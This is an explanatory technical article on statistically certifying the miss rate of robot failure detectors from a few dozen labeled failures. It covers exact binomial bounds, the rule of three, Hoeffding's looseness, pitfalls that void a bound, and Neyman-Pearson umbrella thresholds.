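# Certifying a robot failure detector's miss rate from a small number of labeled failures

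## Robot failure detectors, their misses and why labeled failures are few

A robot failure detector is a program that monitors a robot and raises an alarm when the robot is failing or about to fail, so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. Interest in these detectors has grown because many robots now run on neural networks that learn from human demonstrations and sometimes fail in ways their designers did not foresee. A detector can raise a false alarm during an attempt that would have succeeded, which wastes time, or miss a failure, which can damage equipment or injure someone. Its miss rate is the share of failures that pass without an alarm. Certifying a miss rate means proving an upper limit on it, which requires recorded failures, and usually only a few dozen are available.

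### A robot arm and its alarms

In the experiments in *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a detector of the same name, a Franka Emika Panda, a single robot arm with a gripper, attempts 13 tasks such as placing a marker in a cup, putting a lid on a pot or unfolding a cloth. The arm's *policy*, the program that turns what the robot senses into actions, is a vision-language-action model. This large neural network takes in camera images, the state of the arm and a written instruction, and returns a short sequence of movements. The arm carries out some or all of the sequence, and the policy then computes a new one from new images.

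A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, and a *labeled failure* is a rollout that a person or a reliable check has marked as failed. The researchers ended every rollout of the marker task after 400 time steps and marked it as a success or a failure. For each task, they gathered 30 labeled failures and 30 successes.

During a rollout the detector reads the policy's internal activations and computes a *score*, which is higher when the situation looks more suspicious. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a preset *threshold*. Suppose the gripper closes just beside the marker and then moves, empty, to the cup. If the score stays below the threshold throughout, the detector has missed a failure. Now suppose the arm fumbles the marker, picks it up on the second try and drops it into the cup, but the score reaches the threshold during the fumble. That is a false alarm, though an understandable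 one. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* that many of their detector's false alarms came from rollouts in which the robot stalled or corrected itself before it succeeded.

The *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the probability that a failing rollout raises no alarm. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the probability that a successful rollout raises one. Robotics papers often report the true positive rate instead, the share of failures caught, so a true positive rate of 90% means a miss rate of 10%. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Engineers care about both rates because a detector that always raises an alarm has a miss rate of zero but is useless.

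### One number per rollout

A marker rollout produces a stream of scores. With a constant threshold, the alarm sounds if and only if the highest score reaches the threshold, so the stream can be reduced to its maximum. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this for each calibration rollout, as do several other detectors.

For a failed rollout, the maximum should cover only the readings up to the moment of failure, since a later alarm can't prevent it. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) define that moment as when the policy makes an obvious mistake or its progress stalls so badly that someone needs to intervene. They count a failure as caught in time only if the alarm comes at or before that moment.

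Stopping the count there also removes a distortion. Successful rollouts often end as soon as the robot finishes, whereas failed ones run until time is up. In one of Rao and colleagues' simulated settings, successes lasted 15.5 planning steps on average, and failures ran to the limit of 28, 30 or 52. A longer rollout has more chances to produce a high score. In the extreme case, *SAFE* points out, a detector that only counted elapsed time would separate failures from successes perfectly, even though it would give an operator no more information than a clock.

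Reducing each rollout to its highest score also matters for the statistics. Readings within a rollout resemble each other, since a gripper that is empty now will probably be empty a moment later. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that data from working robots tend to be correlated in time, which violates the assumption behind the usual guarantees. Sixty failed rollouts may contain thousands of readings, and counting each reading as separate evidence would give a far too optimistic limit on the miss rate. With one score per rollout there are 60 observations, and the guarantee then needs an assumption about episodes and not about time steps, as Rao and colleagues put it. The observations are independent if the team resets the scene between rollouts and nothing carries over from one to the next.

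### Thresholds set on successes alone

Most current detectors take their threshold from successful rollouts. For example, Rao and colleagues record 50 successes, reduce each to a single peak value, sort the peaks from lowest to highest and put the threshold at the 46th. If a new success comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 51st among all the peaks. Five of those ranks lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 51, just under their 10% target. This way of turning a rank into a guarantee is called conformal prediction. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) applies the same method to 19 successes per task, with the threshold at the highest peak, which limits false alarms to 1 in 20.

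*SAFE* uses a more elaborate version in which the threshold changes during the rollout. It trains its score on both failures and successes but sets its threshold from successes only, so its guarantee covers only false alarms. *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on *SAFE*, keeps that arrangement. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) sets its threshold from expert demonstrations held out from the detector's training.

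The guarantee on false alarms does not limit misses. If a detector output random numbers, setting its threshold at the 46th lowest of the 50 peak scores from successful runs would still keep false alarms under 10%, because the argument about ranks works for any score. But the detector would miss about 90% of failures.

Real detectors can miss nearly all failures in some settings. Rao and colleagues tested STAC, a detector that checks whether a policy's successive plans agree with each other. In every setting, they used 50 successes to set the threshold and aimed for 10% false alarms. With one policy, STAC caught 90% of failures on one simulated benchmark but only 6% on another. On the second benchmark, the policy carried out each plan completely before making the next, so STAC had no overlap to compare. Calibrating on successes would not have revealed this problem.

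Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, prove a limit on false alarms for their detector, FIPER, but note that it describes how well FIPER recognizes successes, "not failures". They add that a matching result for failures would require failure data, which they deliberately do without. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, likewise acknowledges that Sentinel, a detector that includes STAC, has no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and that getting one would take unsuccessful rollouts as well as successful ones.

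Podolinsky and colleagues are an exception. Their method uses successes and failures together to certify both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at once. They compared their detector with four others (SAFE, STAC, ActProbe and FailureSpot) and found that all four guarantee something about false alarms but nothing about misses. Their method returns no threshold when the recorded rollouts cannot support the requested rates, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. This is inconvenient but informative, whereas calibrating on successes alone always gives a threshold without showing whether the detector catches failures.

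### Why failures are hard to come by

Collecting more failures for the proof is hard, partly because good policies seldom fail. One policy that Rao and colleagues tested succeeded in 96.3% of its simulated attempts. At that rate, collecting 60 failures would take about 1,600 attempts, or 27 hours of continuous operation on a physical robot that managed one attempt a minute. Podolinsky and colleagues found that their policies succeeded on most episodes of a standard benchmark, so they added a harder one to obtain enough failures. The *SAFE* team dropped a simulated task because the policy succeeded at it 98% of the time.

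Experiments on physical robots yield few labeled failures. The monitors in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) had at most 11 failures to learn from on a stove task and 14 on a task with cups. Researchers can provoke more failures by making the task harder. Römer and colleagues did this, for instance, by changing the sizes of blocks and twisting a rope that the robot had to fold. But provoked failures may differ from those in ordinary use, so a limit on the miss rate proved for provoked failures may not hold for ordinary ones.

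Römer and colleagues argue that failures often cannot be generated on purpose, because doing so would endanger the robot and its surroundings. Agia describes failures in deployment as costly and often irreversible. Rolland and colleagues consider a complete list of *failure modes* infeasible outside controlled settings. A failure mode is a kind of failure with its own cause, such as a dropped object or a missed grasp.

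Someone also has to label each rollout as a success or failure and, if timely alarms matter, decide when the failure began. For the surgical robot, the researchers averaged three annotators' estimates of when most failures began. This burden is shrinking. Podolinsky and colleagues had a commercial AI model label their rollouts from video for about one cent per failed episode, and failures are now scarcer than labels. Automatic labels can be wrong, however. Rao and colleagues saw a small number of simulated episodes that the simulator recorded as failures even though the robot completed the task. When the detector correctly raises no alarm in such an episode, that counts as a miss.

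Finally, many detectors learn their score from labeled failures, and a detector tends to look better on those than on new ones. Setting or testing the threshold therefore requires separate failures, called *calibration failures*, whose number is *n*. Podolinsky and colleagues used 65% of their episodes from familiar tasks for training and only 10% for calibration. If failures are split in the same proportions, a hundred of them leave about ten for calibration.

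### What a guarantee about misses can mean

On the stove task, the best monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* caught 8 of 11 failures, a miss rate of 27% in that sample. Its true miss rate is the share it would miss over an endless run of failures under the same conditions, and nobody can observe that directly. The sample rate can be far from the true rate. A detector with a true miss rate of 10% might well miss 3 failures in one set of 60 (5%) and 10 in another (17%). The exact binomial bound, which the next section derives, converts a count of misses into an upper limit on the true rate.

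Any such conversion needs an assumption about how the calibration failures relate to later ones. The simplest is that they are *independent draws*, meaning that each failure comes from the same pool of possible failures and knowing one gives no information about the others. A weaker assumption is that the calibration failures and the new failure are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so the new one is equally likely to be any of them. Independent draws are always exchangeable, but exchangeable failures can be dependent. For example, if a team shuffles a fixed set of 61 recorded failures, calibrates on 60 and treats the last as new, the 61 are exchangeable but not independent, because the 60 already drawn narrow down what the last can be. Exchangeability breaks, for example, when the robot moves to new tasks or surroundings.

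The *target miss rate*, α, is the highest miss rate the user will accept. The *tolerated risk*, δ, is the accepted probability that the true miss rate exceeds α because the calibration failures were unrepresentative by chance. Podolinsky and colleagues set δ at 10%.

A guarantee on a detector's miss rate can hold on average or, more strongly, with high confidence. If a thousand engineers with identical robots each collect 60 failures and set a threshold from them, their thresholds will differ by chance, and so will their true miss rates. An *average guarantee* means that the probability of missing the next failure is at most α, averaged over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. An average guarantee of 10% would still hold if half of the engineers had a miss rate of 5% and the other half 15%. A *high-confidence guarantee* means that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw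 of calibration failures, the detector's miss rate is at most α. With δ at 5%, no more than about 50 of the thousand engineers would end up with a detector whose miss rate exceeds α. An engineer who has one robot and one set of failures will usually want the high-confidence guarantee, which requires more failures.

From here on, the running example is an engineer with the Panda arm who has set aside 60 labeled failures that were not used to train the detector, as many as *SAFE* collected for two of its tasks. For each failure, the engineer records the detector's highest score up to the moment of failure. The engineer treats the 60 as independent draws from the failures the arm will produce in the future. The target miss rate is 10%. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would miss six of the 60 on average, so finding six misses cannot by itself show that the true rate is 10% or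 lower.

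## Exact binomial bounds for a detector with a fixed threshold

To show at 95% confidence that the miss rate is 10% or lower, the detector can miss at most one of the 60 failures. Two misses give an upper limit of 10.1%. Both results come from the exact binomial bound, which applies when the engineer fixed the threshold before looking at the failures. A threshold set from successful rollouts, as in most current detectors, meets that condition as long as nobody used the 60 failures to train the detector.

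### Deriving the bound

With the threshold fixed, each calibration failure is like one toss of a biased coin. The detector misses it with probability p, the true miss rate, and catches it with probability 1 − p. Because the failures are independent draws, so are the tosses, and the number of misses follows the binomial distribution. The probability of k or fewer misses among n failures is

P(k or fewer) = the sum, for j from 0 to k, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

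where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j failures the detector misses. This probability falls steadily as p rises, since a worse detector is less likely to miss so few.

Suppose the detector misses one of the 60 labeled failures. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would miss at most one about 19% of the time, so 5% is consistent with this result. At a true rate of 10%, it would do so only 1.4% of the time. The exact binomial upper bound is the largest miss rate p for which the probability of at most the observed number of misses is at least δ. For one miss in 60 and δ = 5%, the bound is 7.7%.

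*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport et al., 2025) uses the same definition to test predictions of where a simulated system, such as a drone, can end up. It finds the bound numerically, which is easy because the probability is monotonic in p. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi et al., 2026), which presents a procedure for accepting or rejecting control policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot see, gives an equivalent formula. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any statistics package can compute.

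For any true miss rate p, the engineer's limit is wrong if it falls below p. This happens only when the detector misses so few failures that, at that miss rate, the probability of missing that many or fewer is under δ. Let c be the highest such count. The limit is wrong exactly when the detector misses c or fewer failures, which has probability under δ. The proof doesn't depend on how good the detector is or how its scores are distributed.

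The method goes back to Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. They considered n units drawn at random from a very large population in which an unknown proportion p has some characteristic. They used "confidence" to mean the proportion of times that a rule for computing limits is right in the long run. So the 95% is how often the rule is right, not the probability that this particular detector's miss rate is below 7.7%.

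### Zero misses and the rule of three

When the detector misses nothing, the sum has a single term. A detector with miss rate p catches all n failures with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives the bound

p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

Even if a detector misses none of 10 failures, the upper limit on its miss rate at 95% confidence is 25.9%. If it misses none, getting the limit below 5% takes at least 59 failures. The table shows the limits for zero, one and two misses.

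| Failures tested | 0 misses | 1 miss | 2 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% | 50.7% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |

The first miss raises the limit by more than half. Six misses in 60 failures, a sample miss rate of 10%, give a limit of 18.8%.

For zero misses at 95% confidence, the *rule of three* puts the limit at about 3/n. This follows from the formula because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The rule slightly overestimates the limit, so it is conservative. With 20 failures it gives 15%, while the exact limit is 13.9%. At 90% confidence, the limit is about 2.3/n.

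Louis published a note on the problem in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule widely known in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated the rule for surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations in which no patient lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The true risk could still have been as high as 12 in 100 for the smallest series and 4 in 1,000 for the largest. The same limit of about 12% applies to the miss rate of a detector that has caught 25 failures out of 25.

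Many calculators return a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit and so gives a higher upper limit. For 20 robot trials without a failure, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates an upper limit on the failure rate of 13.9% one-sided and 16.8% two-sided. An engineer who only cares whether the miss rate is too high can use the one-sided limit, provided that was the plan from the start.

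### Slack in the exact bound

The exact bound is often more conservative than necessary because the number of misses must be a whole number. If the true miss rate is 10%, the engineer with 60 failures gets a limit below 10% only after zero or one miss. This happens 1.4% of the time, which is less than the allowed error rate δ of 5%.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) bounds the success rates of robot policies with a tighter version of the binomial bound that meets the chosen confidence level exactly. *Physical AI* describes a bound of this kind that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count. The drawback is that two engineers with identical results can report different limits.

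Approximate formulas also give tighter upper limits, but they can break the guarantee. The usual textbook formula, the sample rate plus a multiple of its standard error, gives a limit of zero when there are no misses, which is absurd. The Wilson interval is a better approximation and gives 4.3% for zero misses in 60. But a detector with a true miss rate of 4.5% would catch all 60 about 6.3% of the time, and each time the Wilson limit would be too low. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) rejects Wilson intervals for this reason. Its safety proof needs limits that hold at every sample size, so it uses wider intervals.

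### Hoeffding's inequality and the claim about 1/α²

Hoeffding's inequality is a general result about averages, and researchers often use it in place of the exact bound because it is easy to work with on paper. Applied to misses, it states that the sample miss rate falls short of the true rate by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives the upper limit

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

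Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid but loose upper limit on the miss rate. At 95% confidence, with zero misses in 60 failures, the limit is 15.8%, more than three times the exact limit of 4.9%. Certifying a 5% miss rate with zero misses takes 600 failures with Hoeffding's inequality and 59 with the exact bound. For a 1% miss rate, the numbers are about 15,000 and 299.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it uses the same margin for every miss rate, and that margin has to be wide enough for rates near 50%, where counts vary most from sample to sample. If the true miss rate is 5%, the chance of catching 59 out of 59 failures is 4.8%, but Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 74%. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which tests language models for very rare bad answers, uses the Chernoff bound instead and finds Hoeffding's extremely loose when the true probability is close to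 zero. Hoeffding also derived stronger versions for low error rates, as *Ensemble Validation* (2016) points out, but people usually quote the simple one.

This matters for an argument in Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They tune warning systems for cars and robots so that the guarantee on the miss rate holds on average, which takes on the order of 1/α labeled failures for a target miss rate of α. They argue that a high-confidence guarantee takes on the order of 1/α² failures, even if the threshold is fixed. If so, halving the target miss rate would quadruple the number of failures needed, and a small robotics team could rarely collect enough for high confidence.

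Their derivation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which they describe as the tightest possible up to constants. That is fair for miss rates near 50% but wrong for rare misses. With zero misses, the exact bound needs only about ln(1/δ)/α failures, so halving the target α doubles the number needed. Dietrich and colleagues give the same scaling. For a 5% target, the method of Luo and colleagues needs about 20 failures and the exact high-confidence bound needs 59. High confidence therefore requires about three times as many failures here, whereas the Hoeffding figure of 600 would suggest thirty times as many.

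The number of labeled failures needed still scales with 1/α if the detector misses a few, as long as its true miss rate is well below the target, say half of it. The number also grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the target, so it becomes very large when the two are close. GS and colleagues calculate that certifying a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence takes 45 episodes if none fails, but 2,275 if 100 fail (4.4%). A detector that is barely good enough therefore needs many labeled failures to certify by any method. Luo and colleagues are also right that catching 30 dangerous situations out of 30 does not prove a 5% miss rate with high confidence, since the exact upper limit in that case is 9.5%.

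### How looking at the failures first voids the bound

The proof assumes that the detector, its threshold and the number of failures were chosen independently of the detector's results on these failures, and that the failures are independent of each other. An engineer can break these assumptions without noticing.

**Training on the same failures.** A detector that memorized its 60 training failures, and raised an alarm only when a rollout matched one of them, would miss none of those 60. The formula would then give an upper limit of 4.9% on its miss rate, but the detector would miss nearly all new failures. Real detectors overfit less than this, but nobody can tell how much less from the training failures alone.

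Failures held back for testing can't be used for training, but testing on fewer of them loosens the error limit. Dietrich and colleagues divided 3,000 simulated runs of an oscillator between fitting a prediction and testing it, and required very high confidence (δ of one in a billion). Testing on 1,500 runs gave an error limit of 1.8%, while testing on only 50 gave 38%. They could easily simulate more runs, but the engineer with the Panda arm can't. If 30 of the 60 failures went to training, the lowest possible limit from the other 30 would be 9.5%.

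**Moving the threshold after seeing the results.** Suppose the engineer plots the peak scores of the 60 failures next to those of some successes and sets the threshold where the two groups separate best. The number of misses among the 60 is then no longer binomial, because this method tends to favor a threshold at which the sample happens to contain fewer misses than the true rate predicts. The engineer can safely choose the threshold from the failures by fixing its rank among their scores in advance, but that needs a separate proof, which the next section gives.

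Choosing between detectors causes the same problem. Suppose the engineer tries 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 10% and with misses independent of the other versions'. The chance that at least one version misses no more than one of the 60 failures is 24%. If the engineer reports only that version, the reported limit will be 7.7% or lower, which is below the true miss rate.

One remedy is to list the candidates beforehand and divide δ by their number, which is called a union bound or Bonferroni correction. With ten candidates, each gets a δ of 0.5%, and zero misses in 60 failures then give a miss-rate limit of 8.5% instead of 4.9%. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), a study of how much robots in a team need to tell each other, applies this correction and also confirms its selected policies on fresh scenarios. Testing only the selected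 detector on fresh failures makes the correction unnecessary, but those failures must be collected or held out from the existing set.

Even the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided limit should not depend on the data. StatPages' online calculator *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* had a rule that based this choice on the observed count. The rule was removed in 2007 because, for some true rates, the resulting intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

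**Stopping when the count looks good.** Recording failures until the limit falls below a target makes a wrong limit more likely. With two misses in 60 failures, the limit is 10.1%, and one more failure that the detector catches would bring it just under 10%. Suppose the true miss rate is 10%, and the engineer recomputes the limit after every failure and stops as soon as it falls below 10%. That can happen at the 29th failure with no misses, the 46th with one, or the 61st with two. The chance of stopping at one of these points, with a limit below the true miss rate, is 9%. If the engineer kept recording failures indefinitely, the limit would be certain to fall below 10% eventually.

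GS and colleagues suggest adding test episodes only while certification still looks feasible. Giving up early is safe because it can't produce a false certificate. But an engineer who recomputes the limit after each addition needs a smaller δ at each check than for a single check. For instance, the engineer could plan two checks, after 36 failures and after 60, with a δ of 2.5% at each. The detector would pass with no misses at the first check or at most one in all 60 failures at the second, where one miss gives a limit of 8.9%.

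Counting several moments of one rollout as separate failures can make the upper limit on the miss rate too low. Suppose a detector reads ten moments from each of six failed rollouts, and within each rollout it either catches all ten or misses all ten. If it misses none, treating the sixty readings as separate failures gives a limit of 4.9%. The correct limit is 39.3%, because there are only six independent observations.

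*Physical AI* warns that whole robot rollouts may also be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. If the engineer collected the 60 failures over six afternoons and the camera was slightly out of place on one afternoon, ten failures might share the same cause. GS and colleagues avoid the problem in simulation by resetting to a fresh random state before every episode. On a physical robot, a careful reset gets close to this but does not remove a fault that lasts all day.

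### What a Bayesian calculation adds

A Bayesian calculation starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the engineer believed about the miss rate before seeing the failures. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which has the same effect as having already seen a misses and b catches. After k misses in n failures, the parameters become a + k and b + n − k. The updated distribution gives the probability that this detector's miss rate is below a chosen limit, which the exact bound does not provide. With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), two misses in 60 give a 95.1% probability that the miss rate is below 10%, so the detector narrowly meets a 95% requirement that it narrowly fails under the exact test.

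The bound depends on the prior, most of all when misses are few. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compare priors meant to express ignorance. With no events in 10 trials, the 95% limits range from nearly zero to 23.8%. They conclude that people should use what they know and state it openly. In their main example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, while a prior based on the old agent's known risk of 0.15% gives 0.11%.

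An engineer could build such a prior from the miss rate of an earlier detector on the same arm. The lower limit would then rest on the assumption that the new detector resembles the old one, and a customer who doubts the resemblance would have no reason to accept the limit. The exact bound holds for any true miss rate, regardless of prior beliefs about it. Some regulators insist on exact intervals for this kind of reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013).

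## Neyman-Pearson classification: choosing the threshold from the labeled failures

The exact binomial bound can only test a threshold that the engineer fixed beforehand. If the detector misses too many of the 60 failures at that threshold, the bound does not give a better one. Neyman-Pearson classification chooses the threshold from the failures' scores. For a target miss rate of 10% and a 5% tolerated risk of exceeding it, the engineer sorts the 60 scores and sets the threshold at the second lowest.

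### Limiting the worse error first

Neyman-Pearson classification keeps the rate of a detector's more serious error at or below a limit α with high probability, while making the rate of the other error as small as possible. For a robot failure detector, the more serious error is a missed failure and the other is a false alarm.

Ordinary training minimizes the total number of errors, which favors the common class. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*, show this effect on gene data from 246 children with neuroblastoma, a cancer, 56 of them at high risk. Three standard methods classified between 31% and 60% of the high-risk patients as low-risk. A Neyman-Pearson classifier with a 5% target reduced that error to 3.8%, but a strict limit on one error can greatly increase the other, and this classifier flagged 76% of the low-risk patients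 as high-risk.

Neyman-Pearson classification is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out the most powerful way to test a hypothesis. Under their result, if we know how likely any set of sensor readings is in failing rollouts and in successful ones, the best detector raises an alarm when the ratio of the first likelihood to the second exceeds a cutoff. In practice nobody knows this ratio, so the detector's learned score stands in for it. Only the order of the scores matters, because any rescaling that preserves the order gives the same alarms once the threshold is rescaled too.

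This literature calls the protected error the "type I error". For a failure detector, that is a missed failure, although in many other fields a type I error is a false alarm. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, call its rate the false positive rate, while Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, call it the false negative rate. It is safest to check which class the limit protects in each paper.

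### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any detector that outputs a score. Its steps, translated to robot failures, are:

1. Split the labeled failures at random into two parts. The default is two halves.
2. Train the score on one part together with the successes.
3. Compute the score of each failure in the other part, the n calibration failures, and sort these scores from lowest to highest.
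4. From n, α and δ alone, find the highest rank k that keeps the chance of a miss rate above α at or below δ.
5. Set the threshold to the k-th lowest score, and raise an alarm when a new rollout's score reaches it.

In the original paper, a high score indicates the less dangerous class, so its ranking is the reverse of the one used here. Rank 59 of 60 in that paper corresponds to rank 2 here.

The engineer with the Panda arm has already set aside 60 failures, so only the last three steps remain. The table shows the result of choosing each rank when the target is 10%. The third column is the true miss rate averaged over all the sets of 60 failures the engineer might have collected.

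| Rank of threshold | Misses among the 60 | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| 6 | 5 | 9.8% | 43.7% |
| 7 | 6 | 11.5% | 60.6% |

At rank 3, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% is slightly above the tolerated 5%, so the algorithm picks rank 2. The naive choice is rank 7, where the detector misses exactly 10% of the sample (six of 60), but the true miss rate then exceeds 10% about 61% of the time. Rank 6 meets the average guarantee, which the next section covers, but its true miss rate still exceeds the target 44% of the time.

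With 61 failures instead of 60, rank 3 has a violation probability of 4.9% and becomes allowed. Suppose, as in a simulation by Tong and colleagues, that the scores of failures and successes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 2 apart. A typical rank 2 threshold from 60 failures then causes false alarms in about 44% of successful rollouts, and a typical rank 3 threshold from 61 failures in about 37%. If the threshold with a miss rate of exactly 10% were known, it would cause false alarms in only 24%, so certifying the miss rate from 60 failures adds about 20 percentage points. Scores that separate failures from successes better reduce all these false alarm rates. If the averages are 3 apart, the 44% falls to about 12%.

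The split in the first step involves a similar tradeoff, because using more failures for training gives a better score, while using more for calibration allows a higher rank. Tong and colleagues also repeat the random split several times and combine the resulting detectors by vote. Their proof covers only a single split, so they rely on simulations to support the vote.

The algorithm suits neural networks, whose raw scores are often badly calibrated. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025) on networks that classify molecules, for example by whether they cause mutations. Existing networks exceeded the intended limit on the more serious error in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments, while those with an umbrella threshold stayed at the chosen levels.

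### Why the rank is enough

Assume first that no two failures ever receive the same score. Let q be the fixed but unknown score below which exactly 10% of all future failures fall. A threshold misses at most 10% of failures if and only if it is at or below q.

So the rank 2 threshold is too high only if the second-lowest of the 60 scores lies above q. That happens when at most one of the 60 failures scores below q. Each failure does so with probability 10%, independently of the others, so the chance is

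0.9^60 + 60 × 0.1 × 0.9^59 = 0.2% + 1.2% = 1.4%.

The same argument works for any rank, sample size and target. If M is the true miss rate with the threshold at rank k, then

P(M > α) = the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j).

This is the probability of at most k − 1 hits in n independent draws, each with probability α of a hit. The proof assumes only that the calibration failures are independent draws from the same pool as future failures and that the score was not trained on them. It holds for any detector, policy or distribution of scores.

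The formula also gives the whole distribution of the true miss rate. For each of the n calibration scores, the share of all future failures that score below it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and these shares are independent. The true miss rate is the k-th smallest share, so it follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whose average is k/(n + 1). For rank 2 of 60, the average is 3.3%, and about 90% of calibration sets would give a true miss rate between 0.6% and 7.7%.

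As with thresholds set on successes, the guarantee holds even if the scores are random numbers. The quality of the score affects only the false alarm rate. With random scores, the rank 2 threshold would miss only about 3% of failures, but it would raise an alarm in about 97% of successful rollouts.

Zhao and colleagues had already used the beta distribution, but they chose the rank by requiring the average miss rate plus 1/√δ standard deviations to be at most α. With 60 failures, a 10% target and a 5% tolerated risk, the highest rank that meets this condition is 1. Tong and colleagues compute the binomial sum directly, which allows rank 2.

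### Tied scores

Some detectors give many rollouts the same score, for example when the score counts how many of ten checks a rollout fails. The guarantee still holds as long as the alarm sounds when the score is at or above the threshold.

To see why, let q now be the highest threshold at which the true miss rate is at most α. If several failures can share the score q, the chance that a failure scores at or below q is at least α. The rank k threshold exceeds q only if at most k − 1 calibration failures score at or below q. This becomes less likely as the chance per failure increases, so the formula above gives an upper limit on P(M > α) instead of an exact value.

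The alarm must sound at or above the threshold, because sounding only above it would break the guarantee. Suppose 30% of failures score exactly zero, the lowest possible score. About 18 of 60 labeled failures will then score zero, so the threshold, which is the second-lowest failure score, is almost certainly zero. An alarm that sounds only above zero would miss 30% of failures. An alarm that also sounds at zero would flag every rollout, which is useless in practice but correctly reflects that no threshold on this score can catch those failures without flagging everything.

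### The same inequality as the exact binomial bound

If there are no ties, a threshold at rank k misses k − 1 of the calibration failures. The umbrella algorithm allows rank k when, at a true miss rate of α, the probability of at most k − 1 misses is no more than δ. This is the same condition under which the exact binomial upper limit for k − 1 misses is at or below α, so the limits from the previous section apply here too: 4.9% for rank 1 of 60, 7.7% for rank 2 and 10.1% for rank 3.

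An engineer who takes the threshold from the failures gets the same limit as one who fixed it beforehand, if they choose the rank in advance. The previous section warned against moving a threshold after looking at the results, because the engineer then tends to stop where the sample happens to contain few misses. With a fixed rank, the sample always contains k − 1 misses, so the engineer can't pick a threshold for its low count. Chance affects only where the threshold lands, and the miss rate there follows a beta distribution exactly.

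After seeing the scores, the engineer can still lower the threshold without losing the guarantee, since a lower threshold can only catch more failures. Raising it can break the guarantee. If the engineer is willing to move the threshold up to rank 4 whenever the gap above the second-lowest score looks wide, the chance of a miss rate above 10% can be as high as 13.7%.

An engineer who calibrates several detectors on the same 60 failures and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms has to divide δ by the number of detectors, as in the previous section. Rank 2 has a violation probability of 1.4%, below the 5% allowed, so the engineer can compare three detectors this way and still use rank 2.

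### Choosing the target after seeing the scores

Many teams don't have a target miss rate in mind and want to see how many false alarms each one would cause. Tong and colleagues designed NP-ROC bands to show this. An ordinary ROC curve plots the sample rates of the two errors at each threshold. An NP-ROC plot instead places each threshold horizontally at the upper limit on its true rate for the protected error. For miss rates, this is the exact binomial limit for the threshold's rank. A vertical segment at that position shows a range for the share of successes that correctly raise no alarm, computed from successes held out of training.

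They applied the bands to a data set for predicting state-led mass killings. Only 60 of its 6,365 observations preceded the start of one, the same as the engineer's number of failures. If political scientists would accept up to 40% false alarms, the bands for a random forest, a common machine-learning method, suggested a limit of about 20% on missed killings, at 90% confidence. The limit is loose partly because half of the 60 events went to training.

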